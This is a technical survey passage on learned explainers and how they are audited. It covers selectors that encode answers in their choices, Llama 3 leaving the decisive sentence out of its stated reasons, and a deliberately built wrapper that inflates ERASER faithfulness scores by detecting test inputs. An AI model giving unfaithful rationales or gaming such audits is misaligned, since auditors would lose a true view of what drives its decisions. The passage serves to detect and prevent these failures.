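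A selection can also carry the answer without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to classify film reviews and list the words behind each decision. One review began "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" and ended with either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt told the model to include every word that it had based its selection on. On more than 70 percent of the data, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped. The reviews all came from a template, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary text. Still, Llama 3 left out the same kind of input as L2X and INVASE, even though it had no predictor to coordinate with.

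The researchers also built a small network with attention, a mechanism that weights some inputs more heavily than others. The network predicts as well as possible, but an explanation that marks the most heavily weighted input leaves out the switch.

### How a code gets started

A selector can pass the answer to a predictor in code only if the two agree on what each signal means, and this agreement isn't given to them in advance. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how it can emerge even when the data contain no misleading patterns. They trained a selector to keep about 10 percent of each beer review and gave it no reward for accuracy, so the fragments it kept were arbitrary. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training reviews. A network trained on full reviews was about 58 percent accurate on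 the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence about the beer's smell.

The predictor trained on fragments did not do well on new reviews, which means it had learned accidental patterns, as in ordinary overfitting. In joint training, however, the selector scores higher when it produces patterns the predictor recognizes. Suppose periods happen to be slightly more common in the fragments from positive reviews. The predictor starts to treat a period as a sign of a positive review, so the selector gains by keeping periods in positive reviews and dropping them in negative ones, which turns the accidental pattern into a dependable signal. Liu and colleagues give an example, which they call cherry-picked, where the entire rationale for a positive rating was a period.

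*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already described this failure in text models and named it degeneration. In its simplest example, the selector keeps the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. This one-word rationale predicts the label perfectly, so it satisfies the usual requirements without explaining anything.

The paper also looks for degeneration in practice, using the rationale model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola on descriptions of a beer's appearance. The model tended to select color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these descriptions start with a color, so training could have produced a code in which the selector picks some colors for positive reviews and others for negative ones. Drinkers may also prefer some colors, so the selections alone don't prove a code. But the model was less accurate on held-out reviews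 than a network given the full text (76.4 percent versus 82.3 percent), which is consistent with a code that worked mainly on the training data.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. This was meant to help it find reasons for that label, but it also made the label easier to encode. On a balanced version of the appearance task, the predictor's accuracy rose from 81.4 to 87.0 percent, almost the same as with the full text. The researchers then trained a new network on only the words the selector had left out, and it reached 85.8 percent, up from 74.6 percent without the hint. With the hint, the selector left out nearly all the evidence, yet the predictor did better than before.

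Tests against human annotations led to the same conclusion. When the selector kept 10 percent of each review, the hint raised accuracy from 82 to 87 percent, but the share of selected words that matched the annotations fell from 86 to 68 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model with the worse explanations.

The type of label may matter too. Lei and colleagues had used exact ratings, and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* suggests that these give the selector more detailed feedback than positive and negative labels, which makes a code less likely. When the researchers retrained the model on exact ratings, 90 percent of the selected words matched the annotations. Many audit questions, such as whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, have yes-or-no answers and so provide only the coarser feedback.

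### Stuck on a poor selection

Joint training can also produce bad explanations even when the selection doesn't encode the answer. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes interlocking, in which the predictor adapts to a poor early selection and training then no longer pushes the selector to change it.

A review might have two sentences, of which sentence 1 is the better evidence. If the selector happens to show only sentence 2 early in training, the predictor learns to use only that sentence. When the selector later shows sentence 1, the predictor's predictions are poor, so the selector goes back to sentence 2. The paper illustrates this with the following losses, where lower is better.

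| | Predictor has learned sentence 1 | Predictor has learned sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But if both networks have settled on sentence 2, with a loss of 2, neither can improve by changing alone. Changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

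Gradual change doesn't help either. If the selector shows sentence 1 in 10 percent of cases, the loss rises to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. With only these two predictors available, switching to the one for sentence 1 lowers the loss only once the selector shows that sentence more than two-thirds of the time, and by then the loss has reached about 7.3. Training follows the direction that lowers the loss, so it stays where it is.

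The paper proves that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss changes linearly as the selector shifts probability from one sentence to the other. The lowest achievable loss at each point is therefore the minimum of many straight lines, which forms a concave curve that can rise in the middle and fall toward both ends. At each end, the selector always shows the same sentence, and training can settle at the wrong end.

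To test this, the researchers deliberately gave the predictor a bad start by training it for 20 passes on only the first sentence of each beer review. They then trained it jointly with the selector on ratings of the palate, or how the beer feels in the mouth. First sentences usually describe appearance, and only 0.2 percent of the test reviews had their palate evidence there. The selector still chose the first sentence in every test review. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the human annotations on a scale from 0 to 100, was 0.6.

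In another experiment, they added a comma or a period to the start of each review as a weak clue to the label. When the punctuation matched the label 70 percent of the time, the model had an accuracy of 83.9 percent and an F1 score of 47.3. At 75 percent, accuracy fell only to 80.0 percent, but F1 fell to 0.6 because the selector again chose the first sentence every time.

The researchers set up both experiments to cause interlocking. The effect was milder on unaltered reviews, where a selector trained on smell or palate ratings chose sentences about the overall impression in more than 20 percent of reviews during the first seven passes. The paper proposes a fix, but *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) argues that existing fixes only mitigate the problem.

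Interlocking depends on how training begins, so comparing separately trained copies of the explainer may reveal it. The comparison might also expose an arbitrary code, since nothing requires the copies to use the same pixel for a 3. It is less likely to reveal a missing control-flow feature, because every copy scores higher by leaving out troponin.

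## Does a separate evaluator stop the explainer from giving away the answer?

To keep the scorer from learning to infer the answer from the selector's choices, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, an independent evaluator network that trains without seeing those choices.

For every training case, a coin toss for each input decides whether EVAL-X sees it. EVAL-X then learns to predict the answer from the inputs that remain, by maximizing

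E[ log q(*y* | m(*x*, *r*)) ]

This is the L2X and INVASE objective without the size penalty, and with coin tosses *r* in place of the selector's choice *s*. The tosses don't depend on the case, so the pattern of visible and hidden inputs contains no information about the answer, and EVAL-X can improve only by using the visible values. Jethani and colleagues prove that an ideally trained EVAL-X gives the true probability of the answer for any set of visible values. They also compared EVAL-X with a collection of networks, each trained on one subset of inputs, and the evaluations were similar.

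Post-hoc accuracy, the measure used for L2X, is less reliable because the target network had little or no training on nearly blank inputs. Training a new network on the finished selections avoids this problem, but the new network can learn the code the explainer uses to signal the answer through its selections.

### Training against the evaluator

Jethani and colleagues also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor, like EVAL-X, trains only on random selections of inputs. Its selector learns to choose a few inputs from which this predictor predicts accurately. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector, the two can't learn a shared code. Users can also train the predictor first and the selector afterwards, with similar results.

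For comparison, the researchers built BASE-X, which uses the same training technique and size penalty as REAL-X but trains its two networks jointly, so any difference in results should come from REAL-X's separate predictor. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each explainer's own predictor uses the selections and when EVAL-X uses the same selections.

| Explainer | MNIST, own predictor | MNIST, EVAL-X | Chest X-rays, own predictor | Chest X-rays, EVAL-X |
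|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |

On MNIST, L2X falls from near-perfect accuracy to about chance, as one would expect if the single pixels it selects encode the answer. On the X-rays, chance is about 50%. The test set had only 300 images, so each accuracy figure has a random error of about three percentage points. The three jointly trained explainers are therefore hard to distinguish from chance, while REAL-X is clearly better.

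But a low EVAL-X score doesn't prove encoding. Because coin tosses decide which pixels EVAL-X receives in training, it gets about half of each MNIST image, or 392 pixels on average, and rarely fewer than 350. A one-pixel image is very different from that training data. The difference hardly matters for L2X, since one pixel's brightness can't identify a digit anyway. It may matter for INVASE, which kept much the same pixels for every digit. A selection that never changes can't encode anything, yet INVASE's accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Some of that fall is probably due to EVAL-X predicting poorly on an unfamiliar pattern. REAL-X also has an advantage in this comparison, because its selector was trained against the same kind of predictor as EVAL-X.

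Other evidence for REAL-X doesn't depend on EVAL-X. On the three artificial datasets where one input decides which others matter, REAL-X selected that input in every case, compared with 24 to 62 percent of cases for the jointly trained explainers. It found 93 to 98 percent of all relevant inputs, but 3 to 11 percent of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1 to 3 percent for INVASE.

Two radiologists also ranked the explainers on 50 chest X-rays, based on which selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. The order of the selections varied so that it would not identify the methods, and ties were allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X, where lower is better. Expert judgment is a reasonable standard here because the explainers' task was to explain the recorded diagnoses. It would be a poor standard for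 auditing a classifier that relies on the scanner model, since radiologists would prefer an explanation that marks the heart over one that marks signs of the scanner.

### Testing what the explainer left out

Another approach is to check whether the inputs that the explainer didn't select still predict the answer. If they do, the explainer has missed something. Puli and colleagues analyze two tests of this kind, ROAR ("remove and retrain") and FRESH. As they describe them, both train a network to predict the answer from the unselected inputs. ROAR blanks out the selected inputs, while FRESH deletes them. An explanation gets the top score if the remaining inputs are useless for prediction.

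Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation can get this top score. In their proof, which uses the three-bit example, the explanation shows whichever of *a* and *b* the answer follows and always hides *c*.

Suppose *c* is 1, so the explainer shows *a* and leaves out *b* and *c*. The answer doesn't depend on *b* in this case, and knowing *c* doesn't help without the value of *a*. The unselected inputs therefore don't predict the answer, so the explanation gets a perfect score on both tests even though it leaves out *c*, which determines which bit the answer follows.

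The researchers found the same problem with real photographs. They built images from four patches, two colored and two showing a cat or a dog. The color of one patch determined which animal was the correct label. An explanation that showed the color and the relevant animal scored 0.69 on ROAR, and so did one that showed only the animal.

### When the best short explanation is a code

EVAL-X does better on the three-bit example, but not well enough to rule out the code. Puli and colleagues score an explanation by the average log-probability EVAL-X gives to the answer. The table compares these scores with those of a jointly trained predictor, assuming both networks are ideal and ignoring the size penalty. Scores are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and scores closer to zero are better.

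| What the selector shows | Jointly trained predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| *c*, and whichever of *a* and *b* the answer follows | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Whichever of *a* and *b* the answer follows | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Nothing if the answer is probably 1, *a* if it is probably 0 | −0.33 | −0.65 |

Unlike the jointly trained predictor, EVAL-X can't read the codes. It predicts with only 70 percent confidence when given *a* = 1, so the code in the third row scores 0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3, or about −0.44.

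Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, a property they call weak detection. At that score, the visible values predict the answer as well as the full input does, so the explainer's choice of which values to show adds no information. A strong detector would rank every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does, but EVAL-X doesn't. The code in the third row scores −0.44, higher than the −0.61 for always showing *a*, which encodes nothing.

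This matters because people want short explanations. If the explainer may show only one input, it can't give the full explanation, and the code has the highest EVAL-X score of the remaining options. A size penalty can have the same effect. Showing *c* as well as the relevant bit raises the score by about 0.12, so REAL-X would drop *c* if the penalty per input were larger than that. Jethani and colleagues set the penalty to 0.05 or 0.1 on the artificial datasets where REAL-X always found the control-flow feature, choosing the values that gave the highest accuracy.

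Puli and colleagues confirmed the problem by letting REAL-X select only one feature. On simulated data with the same kind of rule, its selections matched the code for at least 80 percent of examples. Poor training can't explain this, because the researchers searched directly for the best selection for each example instead of training a selector. On the cat and dog images, where REAL-X could show one patch, its selections matched the code for every image.

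Hsia and colleagues go further and report that two simple encoding schemes get the best possible scores on EVAL-X. This seems to contradict the proof, but the two results may concern different measures. The proof uses log-probabilities, while the original EVAL-X metrics are accuracy and AUC, which depend on whether EVAL-X favors the right answer, not on whether its confidence is justified. In the three-bit example, EVAL-X guesses the value of whichever bit it sees and is right 90 percent of the time with either the code or the full explanation. Anyone who uses EVAL-X to look for hidden control-flow features should therefore report log-probabilities as well as accuracy.

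The proof also assumes that EVAL-X has learned the correct probabilities. Puli and colleagues describe a case where it hasn't. Two of four inputs determine the answer and the other two are noise. The evaluator wrongly treats the first noise input as certain evidence for 1 and the second as certain evidence for 0. An explainer that shows the first noise input when the answer is 1 and the second when it is 0 gets a perfect score, even though its evidence is worthless. Training REAL-X's selector for a high score is a way of searching for such mistakes in the evaluator.

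### Putting a price on encoding

Puli and colleagues turned their definition of encoding into a penalty, which they subtract from the EVAL-X score. They call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between the answer and whether the explainer made this selection, given the visible values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. The number α sets the size of the penalty, and the researchers set it to 20.

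In the three-bit example, the choice between *a* and *b* carries about 0.10 nats of information about the answer. The penalty is therefore about 2.04, which lowers the code's score from −0.44 to −2.48. Always showing *a* still scores −0.61 and the full explanation still scores −0.33, because neither has a penalty.

STRIPE-X scores also have a natural threshold for suspecting encoding. If an explanation doesn't encode, its visible values are at worst uninformative. The evaluator then predicts from how common each answer is, which scores log 0.5, or −0.69, when two answers are equally common. A STRIPE-X score below this therefore indicates encoding, if the estimates are good.

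The researchers applied this method to the words that Llama 3 gave as its reasons for classifying film reviews. The score for its five most common selections was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The method required only the reviews, labels and selections, so an auditor could apply it without knowing how the explainer works internally.

Estimating φ is the difficult part. It requires another network, which predicts whether the explainer would make a given selection from the visible values, with and without the answer. A large α magnifies this network's errors. On the cat and dog images, the full explanation should have had no penalty, but its score fell from −0.34 to −0.38, which corresponds to an error of only 0.002 nats in φ. An error of 0.02 nats would have lowered the score by 0.4, putting it below the threshold.

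A small α, by contrast, lets weak codes go undetected. The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector shows that a large enough α exists for any given pair of explanations, but the required value grows as the code gets weaker. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated explanations they already knew were encoding from ones they knew were not. An auditor facing an unknown explainer has no such labeled explanations to use in choosing α.

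### Scores that the target can inflate

Separate evaluators have an advantage over tests that query the target on incomplete inputs. Hsia and colleagues examined two such tests from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Comprehensiveness measures how much the target's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency measures how much of its confidence remains when only those words are kept.

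Their attack puts the target inside a wrapper with a detector, which is trained to recognize whether the input is a normal text, a set of highlighted words, or a text with those words missing. The wrapper passes normal texts to the original network. It answers with full confidence when it detects highlighted words, and with zero confidence in the original answer when it detects a text without them. Suppose a network is 70 percent confident that a review is positive, and 40 percent confident without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The wrapper lowers the second figure to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7 without changing the prediction or the highlights.

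On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of highlights based on attention from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, an established explanation method, scored without the wrapper. The classifier's performance on ordinary reviews didn't change.

This attack shows that a network's behavior on fragments can be unrelated to its behavior on whole texts, although the attack was deliberate and an ordinary target has no such detector. EVAL-X avoids this weakness when it learns from the target's answers to complete inputs, because the target never receives a fragment. But EVAL-X then no longer tests the target directly, so, like the L2X objective, it can reward inputs that the target doesn't use.

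### Changing the explainer's training

Other researchers have tried to prevent bad selections during training instead of detecting them afterwards. Their designs differ in what they guarantee.

| Design | Change to the training | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement control | An opponent predicts the answer from the unselected inputs | Short selections that predict the answer and leave less information outside get the best score | Ideal predictors; such selections exist |
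| A2R | A second predictor reads the whole input, weighted by the selector | The second predictor's loss has no interlocking trap | Strict assumptions about the shape of the loss |
| Hide&Seek | Random values replace hidden inputs | Blanks can't serve as signals | Replacements look like real inputs |
| Merlin-Arthur | A hostile selector tries to mislead the predictor | A minimum for how informative the selected inputs are | A capable opponent; limits on how features cluster |
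| Sequential selection | The selector sees only inputs it has already revealed | No encoding | None on how well the networks train |

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* introduced complement control to remedy degeneration. It worked best on beer reviews when the selector received the predicted label as a hint, the setting with the most severe degeneration. There, it cut the accuracy of a network reading only the leftover words from 85.8 to 73.6 percent, while the main predictor's accuracy fell only from 87.0 to 85.3 percent. On a related task, it raised the share of selected words that matched human annotations from 68 to 86 percent.

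Even so, 73.6 percent is well above chance, so plenty of evidence remained outside the selections. The design also has the same weakness as ROAR. In the three-bit example, the opponent can't predict anything from *b* and *c* once the explainer has selected *a*, so the design doesn't catch the code.

A2R, from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, addresses a different failure, in which the selector keeps neglecting useful sentences. It adds a second predictor that gets some information from every sentence, so the selector can discover the useful ones. The selector trains with this predictor, and a penalty keeps the two predictors' answers close together. When punctuation matched the label 75 percent of the time, A2R raised the F1 score for palate from 0.6 to 47.9. On unaltered reviews, it raised the score from 51.0 to 58.0. It didn't help after 20 passes of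 misleading pretraining, when the selector still chose the first sentence in 97 percent of reviews. The design also doesn't prevent the selector from encoding the answer in its selections, because the predictor that reads them still trains on them.

### Hiding which inputs are hidden

Hide&Seek, by Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but fills each hidden input with a value drawn at random from the data instead of a blank, so that the predictor can't easily tell which values are real. The selector mixes each real value with a random one in some proportion rather than making a yes-or-no choice. This lets the gradient pass through and makes training fast. Training and explaining 10,000 cases each took five seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X.

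On the three artificial datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek found the switch in about 100 percent of cases and 97 to 99 percent of all relevant inputs. Ellinson and colleagues argue that REAL-X has a harder task because its predictor must handle every possible subset of inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each input added. Their results on credit card records, where the inputs are strongly correlated, fit this argument. With labels generated by the same three rules, REAL-X found 48 to 79 percent of the relevant inputs and Hide&Seek found 87 to 96 percent. Both still selected many irrelevant inputs, which made up 28 to 39 percent of Hide&Seek's selections.

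Ellinson and colleagues say that encoding is theoretically impossible in an idealized version of Hide&Seek, which makes yes-or-no choices and draws each replacement to fit the visible values. Their argument holds if the selection is fixed in advance, but a real selector's choices depend on the inputs, so the argument does not rule out encoding in practice.

Suppose the answer is 0 or 1 and one of the inputs is a coin toss unrelated to it. The selector keeps the coin toss when it happens to equal the answer and hides it otherwise. A random replacement then equals the answer half the time, so the predictor receives a value equal to the answer in 75 percent of cases, although the original coin toss matched it in only 50 percent. The selector's choice of what to hide has added information about the answer to the values the predictor receives. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence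 on the data when they discuss another way of drawing replacements. They saw no sign of encoding in their experiments, which mainly checked whether the explainer omitted the switch.

### Adding an opponent

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an adversary to make codes unreliable. One selector, Merlin, picks inputs that help a classifier, Arthur, give the right answer. A second selector, Morgana, picks inputs from the same image to make Arthur give the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the inputs and may answer "don't know".

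In their example, pictures of boats and islands are equally likely to contain sea and sky. Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur could learn this code. But Morgana can then show the sky in a boat picture, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to stop accepting sea and sky as evidence, which forces Merlin to show the boat.

The same pressure works against the three-bit code. In the version without noise, the answer always equals the relevant bit. Morgana can mislead Arthur by showing the irrelevant bit whenever *a* and *b* differ, which happens in half of all cases. If Merlin shows *c* along with the relevant bit, nothing Morgana can show will mislead Arthur.

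The guarantee is based on two measurements on test data. Completeness is how often Arthur is right with Merlin's inputs, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to fool him. When both are high, Wäldchen and colleagues can put a lower bound on how much the selected inputs reveal about the answer. Unlike earlier proofs for similar games, theirs doesn't assume perfect players or independent inputs.

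The bound is reliable only if Morgana is a strong opponent. If Morgana is too weak to break a code, soundness looks high and the bound is too generous. The bound also has to allow for features that cluster in a few pictures, which is hard to calculate for complex data. In the paper's example, there are 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second has six pictures with one fruit each and one with six fish. Every individual fish and fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence for either. Yet Merlin can show fish for the first class and fruit for the second, and Morgana can exploit this only in the two crowded pictures. The theory also covers only two classes, and the researchers tested it on small datasets such as MNIST.

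### Revealing one input at a time

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prevent the selector from encoding information in its choice of inputs. They prove that a selection reveals nothing about the answer or the hidden inputs if and only if its probability depends only on the selected values. This condition is stricter than the definition from Puli and colleagues, which allows a selection to depend on hidden noise unrelated to the answer.

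Their method, called SUWR, meets the condition by construction. The selector starts with every input hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals more inputs, based only on the values already visible, and revealed inputs stay visible. Because the selector has no access to the hidden values, its choices can't encode anything about them. SUWR is the only design in the table with a guarantee that holds however badly the networks train.

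In the three-bit example, SUWR can give the full explanation by revealing *c* first and then *a* or *b*, depending on the value of *c*. If it can reveal only one bit, it has to choose without looking at the case, and its best possible score is −0.61, which it gets by always showing *a* or always showing *b*.

Oosterhuis and colleagues report that SUWR predicts as well as the best existing methods while selecting few inputs. For small problems with fully known probabilities, they also found the best possible selections by linear programming, which gives a standard for comparison. But SUWR has to choose its first input before seeing any of the case, so that input must be either the same for every case or random. A fixed starting word is unlikely to be informative in every film review, and any useless words the selector reveals stay in the explanation.

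The guarantee also covers only whether the selection gives away the answer, not whether the target uses the selected inputs. Like L2X, SUWR could select the metal tag on the hospital's portable scans even if the classifier relies on the grain of the image.

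## How reliable are networks trained to predict Shapley values?

FastSHAP estimates a Shapley value for every input rather than selecting inputs, and its training compares those estimates with a fixed standard. This prevents the codes that selectors learn, but the estimates can still be inaccurate or easy to misread.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a target network classifies a restaurant review whose important words are "not", "amazing" and "bland". The table gives the target's probability for "negative" when only some of these words are visible.

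| Visible words | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| not | 0.60 |
| amazing | 0.20 |
| bland | 0.80 |
| not, amazing | 0.80 |
| not, bland | 0.90 |
| amazing, bland | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.95 |

Together the words raise the probability by 0.45. The Shapley rule divides this increase among them by averaging the change each word makes when it is revealed, across every possible order of the words.

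| Order | not | amazing | bland |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, amazing, bland | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| not, bland, amazing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| amazing, not, bland | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| amazing, bland, not | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| bland, not, amazing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| bland, amazing, not | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that only Shapley's rule for crediting inputs meets. The credits must add up to the total change. Two inputs that always have the same effect must get equal credit, and an input that never has an effect must get none. If an output is the sum of two others, each input's credit must be the sum of its credits for those two.

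Let *v*(S) be the output when only the inputs in the subset S are visible. The Shapley value of input *i* among *d* inputs is

φᵢ = (1/*d*) × Σ [ *v*(S with *i* added) − *v*(S) ] / C(*d* − 1, |S|)

where the sum covers every subset S that leaves out *i*, and C(*d* − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size. This sum is why an exact calculation needs all 2^*d* subsets, or about 10^59 for a photograph divided into 196 patches.

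### Training FastSHAP

The target learned from complete inputs, so Jethani and colleagues first train a second network, the surrogate, to supply *v*. Like EVAL-X, the surrogate receives random subsets of the inputs, but it learns to reproduce the target's output on the complete input. They then keep it fixed.

The explainer trains next. For each case, the procedure draws a random subset S and adds up the explainer's credits for the inputs in it. The total should equal the change in the surrogate's output when those inputs become visible:

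loss = E[ ( *v*(S) − *v*(nothing visible) − Σ φᵢ for *i* in S )² ]

The probability of drawing a particular subset of size *s* is proportional to 1 / [C(*d*, *s*) × *s* × (*d* − *s*)], which favors very small and very large subsets. With these weights, and when the credits must add up to the right total, the exact Shapley values minimize the loss. *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces this result to Charnes and colleagues (1988).

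With three words, the six subsets of one or two words are equally likely. The exact Shapley values of 0.30, −0.10 and 0.25 predict the true changes with an average squared error of 0.023. Assigning 0.15 to each word also gives the correct total, but the error rises to 0.055.

A correction adjusts the explainer's outputs so that they add up to the right total. If the explainer outputs 0.27, −0.13 and 0.25, the sum is 0.39, which is 0.06 too low. The correction adds a third of the shortfall to each word, giving 0.29, −0.11 and 0.27. The values are now closer to the exact ones overall, although "bland" was right before and is now slightly wrong. Because the correction always makes the total right, a correct total is not evidence that the individual credits are correct. Jethani and colleagues left this step out of their image experiments.

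FastSHAP's speed advantage on small photographs also appears in medical data. In *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023), FastSHAP took 3,597 minutes to train and then explained 2,500 retinal images in 0.66 minutes, while ordinary SHAP took 6,389 minutes to explain them. But training can take more time than it saves. For 3,063 samples of text from hospital records, FastSHAP needed 2,039 minutes of training, while SHAP explained the whole set in 1,343 minutes.

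### No partner to share a code with

FastSHAP has no predictor that could learn a code from the explainer. Training only adds up the explainer's numbers and compares the sums with *v*. The explainer can't influence the random subsets or the surrogate. If the explainer marked a corner pixel to signal that an image shows a 3, its loss would rise, because revealing that pixel hardly changes the surrogate's output.

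The fixed standard also gives credit to control-flow features. In the three-bit example, *c* decides whether the answer follows *a* or *b*. When *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *c* is 1, the full input raises the probability of the answer 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.30 for *a*, −0.10 for *b* and 0.20 for *c*. A jointly trained selector does better by hiding *c*, but FastSHAP's loss rises if it assigns *c* a value of zero for this input.

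This protection applies only to the full list of numbers. If a program displays only the input with the largest credit, positive or negative, it shows *a* whenever *c* is 1 and *b* whenever *c* is 0. A jointly trained selector learns the same code, but here it comes from exact Shapley values. An auditor should therefore read the whole list, or at least check how much credit the hidden inputs have.

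### Learning from rough estimates

*Stochastic Amortization* replaces FastSHAP's loss with ordinary regression on quick, noisy estimates of the Shapley values. If a word's true value is 0.30 and its estimates are 0.10 half the time and 0.50 the other half, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.30, so the noise cancels. If the estimates are 0.15 and 0.55 instead, the explainer learns 0.35, and more training data won't correct it. Consistent with this theory, an estimator with a substantial bias, SGD-Shapley, produced a poor explainer in the experiments.

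On photographs divided into 196 patches, the explainer was much more accurate than the estimates it learned from, even when each estimate used only 512 samples. With equal computation, its accuracy was similar to FastSHAP's. According to the paper, the method may fail if the estimates are very noisy, and it is hard to know in advance how much computation a given accuracy will require.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to systems that learn by trial and error, and introduces a single-sample target that can make a separate network for *v* unnecessary. Stiller and colleagues adapt FastSHAP to networks that model physical processes such as airflow. FastSHAP requires every input to have the same layout, but the sensors in such data may be in different places from case to case. Their explainer handles different grids without retraining, and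 its results are consistent with those of a slow method.

### Errors in single explanations

A low training loss doesn't show how accurate an explainer is. In the restaurant review, even the exact Shapley values leave an error of 0.023, because the effect of "amazing" depends on whether "not" is visible. The lowest possible loss varies from case to case, and finding it requires the slow calculation that FastSHAP is meant to avoid.

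Averages can also hide where the errors are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained an explainer on census data, as in *Stochastic Amortization*, and its mean squared error was 0.014. For the half of cases that their method rated most reliable, the mean squared error was below 0.003, so nearly 90 percent of the total error was in the other half.

An explainer's accuracy depends on its network's capacity and its training data, as *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) points out. Large target networks make training harder. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to train FastSHAP to explain BERT, a language model from 2018. Both the explainer and the target had to fit in memory, which left room for only one text at a time and 32 subsets per text. Training was unstable, and even after extensive tuning it took three days on one processor. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath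 suspect that FastSHAP overfitted on their hospital text.

A perfect explainer would still reproduce any errors in the surrogate. If the surrogate gave "bland" alone a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.80, the Shapley value of "bland" would rise from 0.25 to 0.27, and the other two values would each fall by 0.01. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath compared their surrogates with the original networks on complete inputs and found almost identical AUCs (both 0.997 on heart recordings, for example). This check is useful, but Shapley values depend mostly on incomplete inputs, and there are far too many of those to test them all.

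The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is limited. The explainers in *Stochastic Amortization* did well on images they had not trained on, but those images came from the same dataset as the training images.

### Checking one explanation against a slow method

An auditor can check the explainer on a single output by estimating the Shapley values directly. The auditor reveals the inputs one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over many random orders. In the restaurant review, the contributions of "not" range from 0.10 to 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so an average over 100 random orders has a standard error of about 0.02. That is precise enough to reject a false credit of 0.20, but not one of 0.28.

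Estimating Shapley values from *m* random orders of *d* inputs takes *m* × *d* + 1 runs of the network, so 100 orders of 196 patches take 19,601 runs. A check with fewer runs may be less accurate than the explanation it is testing. In *Stochastic Amortization*, one pass of the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. KernelSHAP's default for 196 patches is 2,440 samples, so most of the disagreement at that setting would come from noise in the check. The paper used one million samples for its reference values.

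Running the slow method on the surrogate tests only the explainer, because the slow method's results and the explainer's share the surrogate's errors. To test the surrogate as well, the auditor could fill in the hidden inputs with many plausible values, run the target on each version, and compare the target's average output with the surrogate's output.

Since an auditor can't check every explanation this way, Monteiro Paes and colleagues train another network to predict where the explainer will be wrong. On two text classifiers, it identified poor explanations almost as well as a method given the actual errors. They blend each doubtful explanation with a slow estimate, in proportions chosen on separate data. Blending reduced the error even when the slow estimate was worse than the original explanation. An auditor should also keep the slow estimate separate, since a blend can hide a disagreement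 worth investigating, and should choose some of the cases to check at random, because the second network can miss errors too.

### What exact values can't answer

Deleting "amazing" from the full review lowers the target's probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.90, so the word makes the full review look more negative. Yet its Shapley value is −0.10, which suggests the opposite. The value is negative because it includes orders in which "amazing" is added before "not", whereas the actual review contains both words. Even an exact Shapley value can therefore have the wrong sign for predicting how the target would respond to deleting a word.

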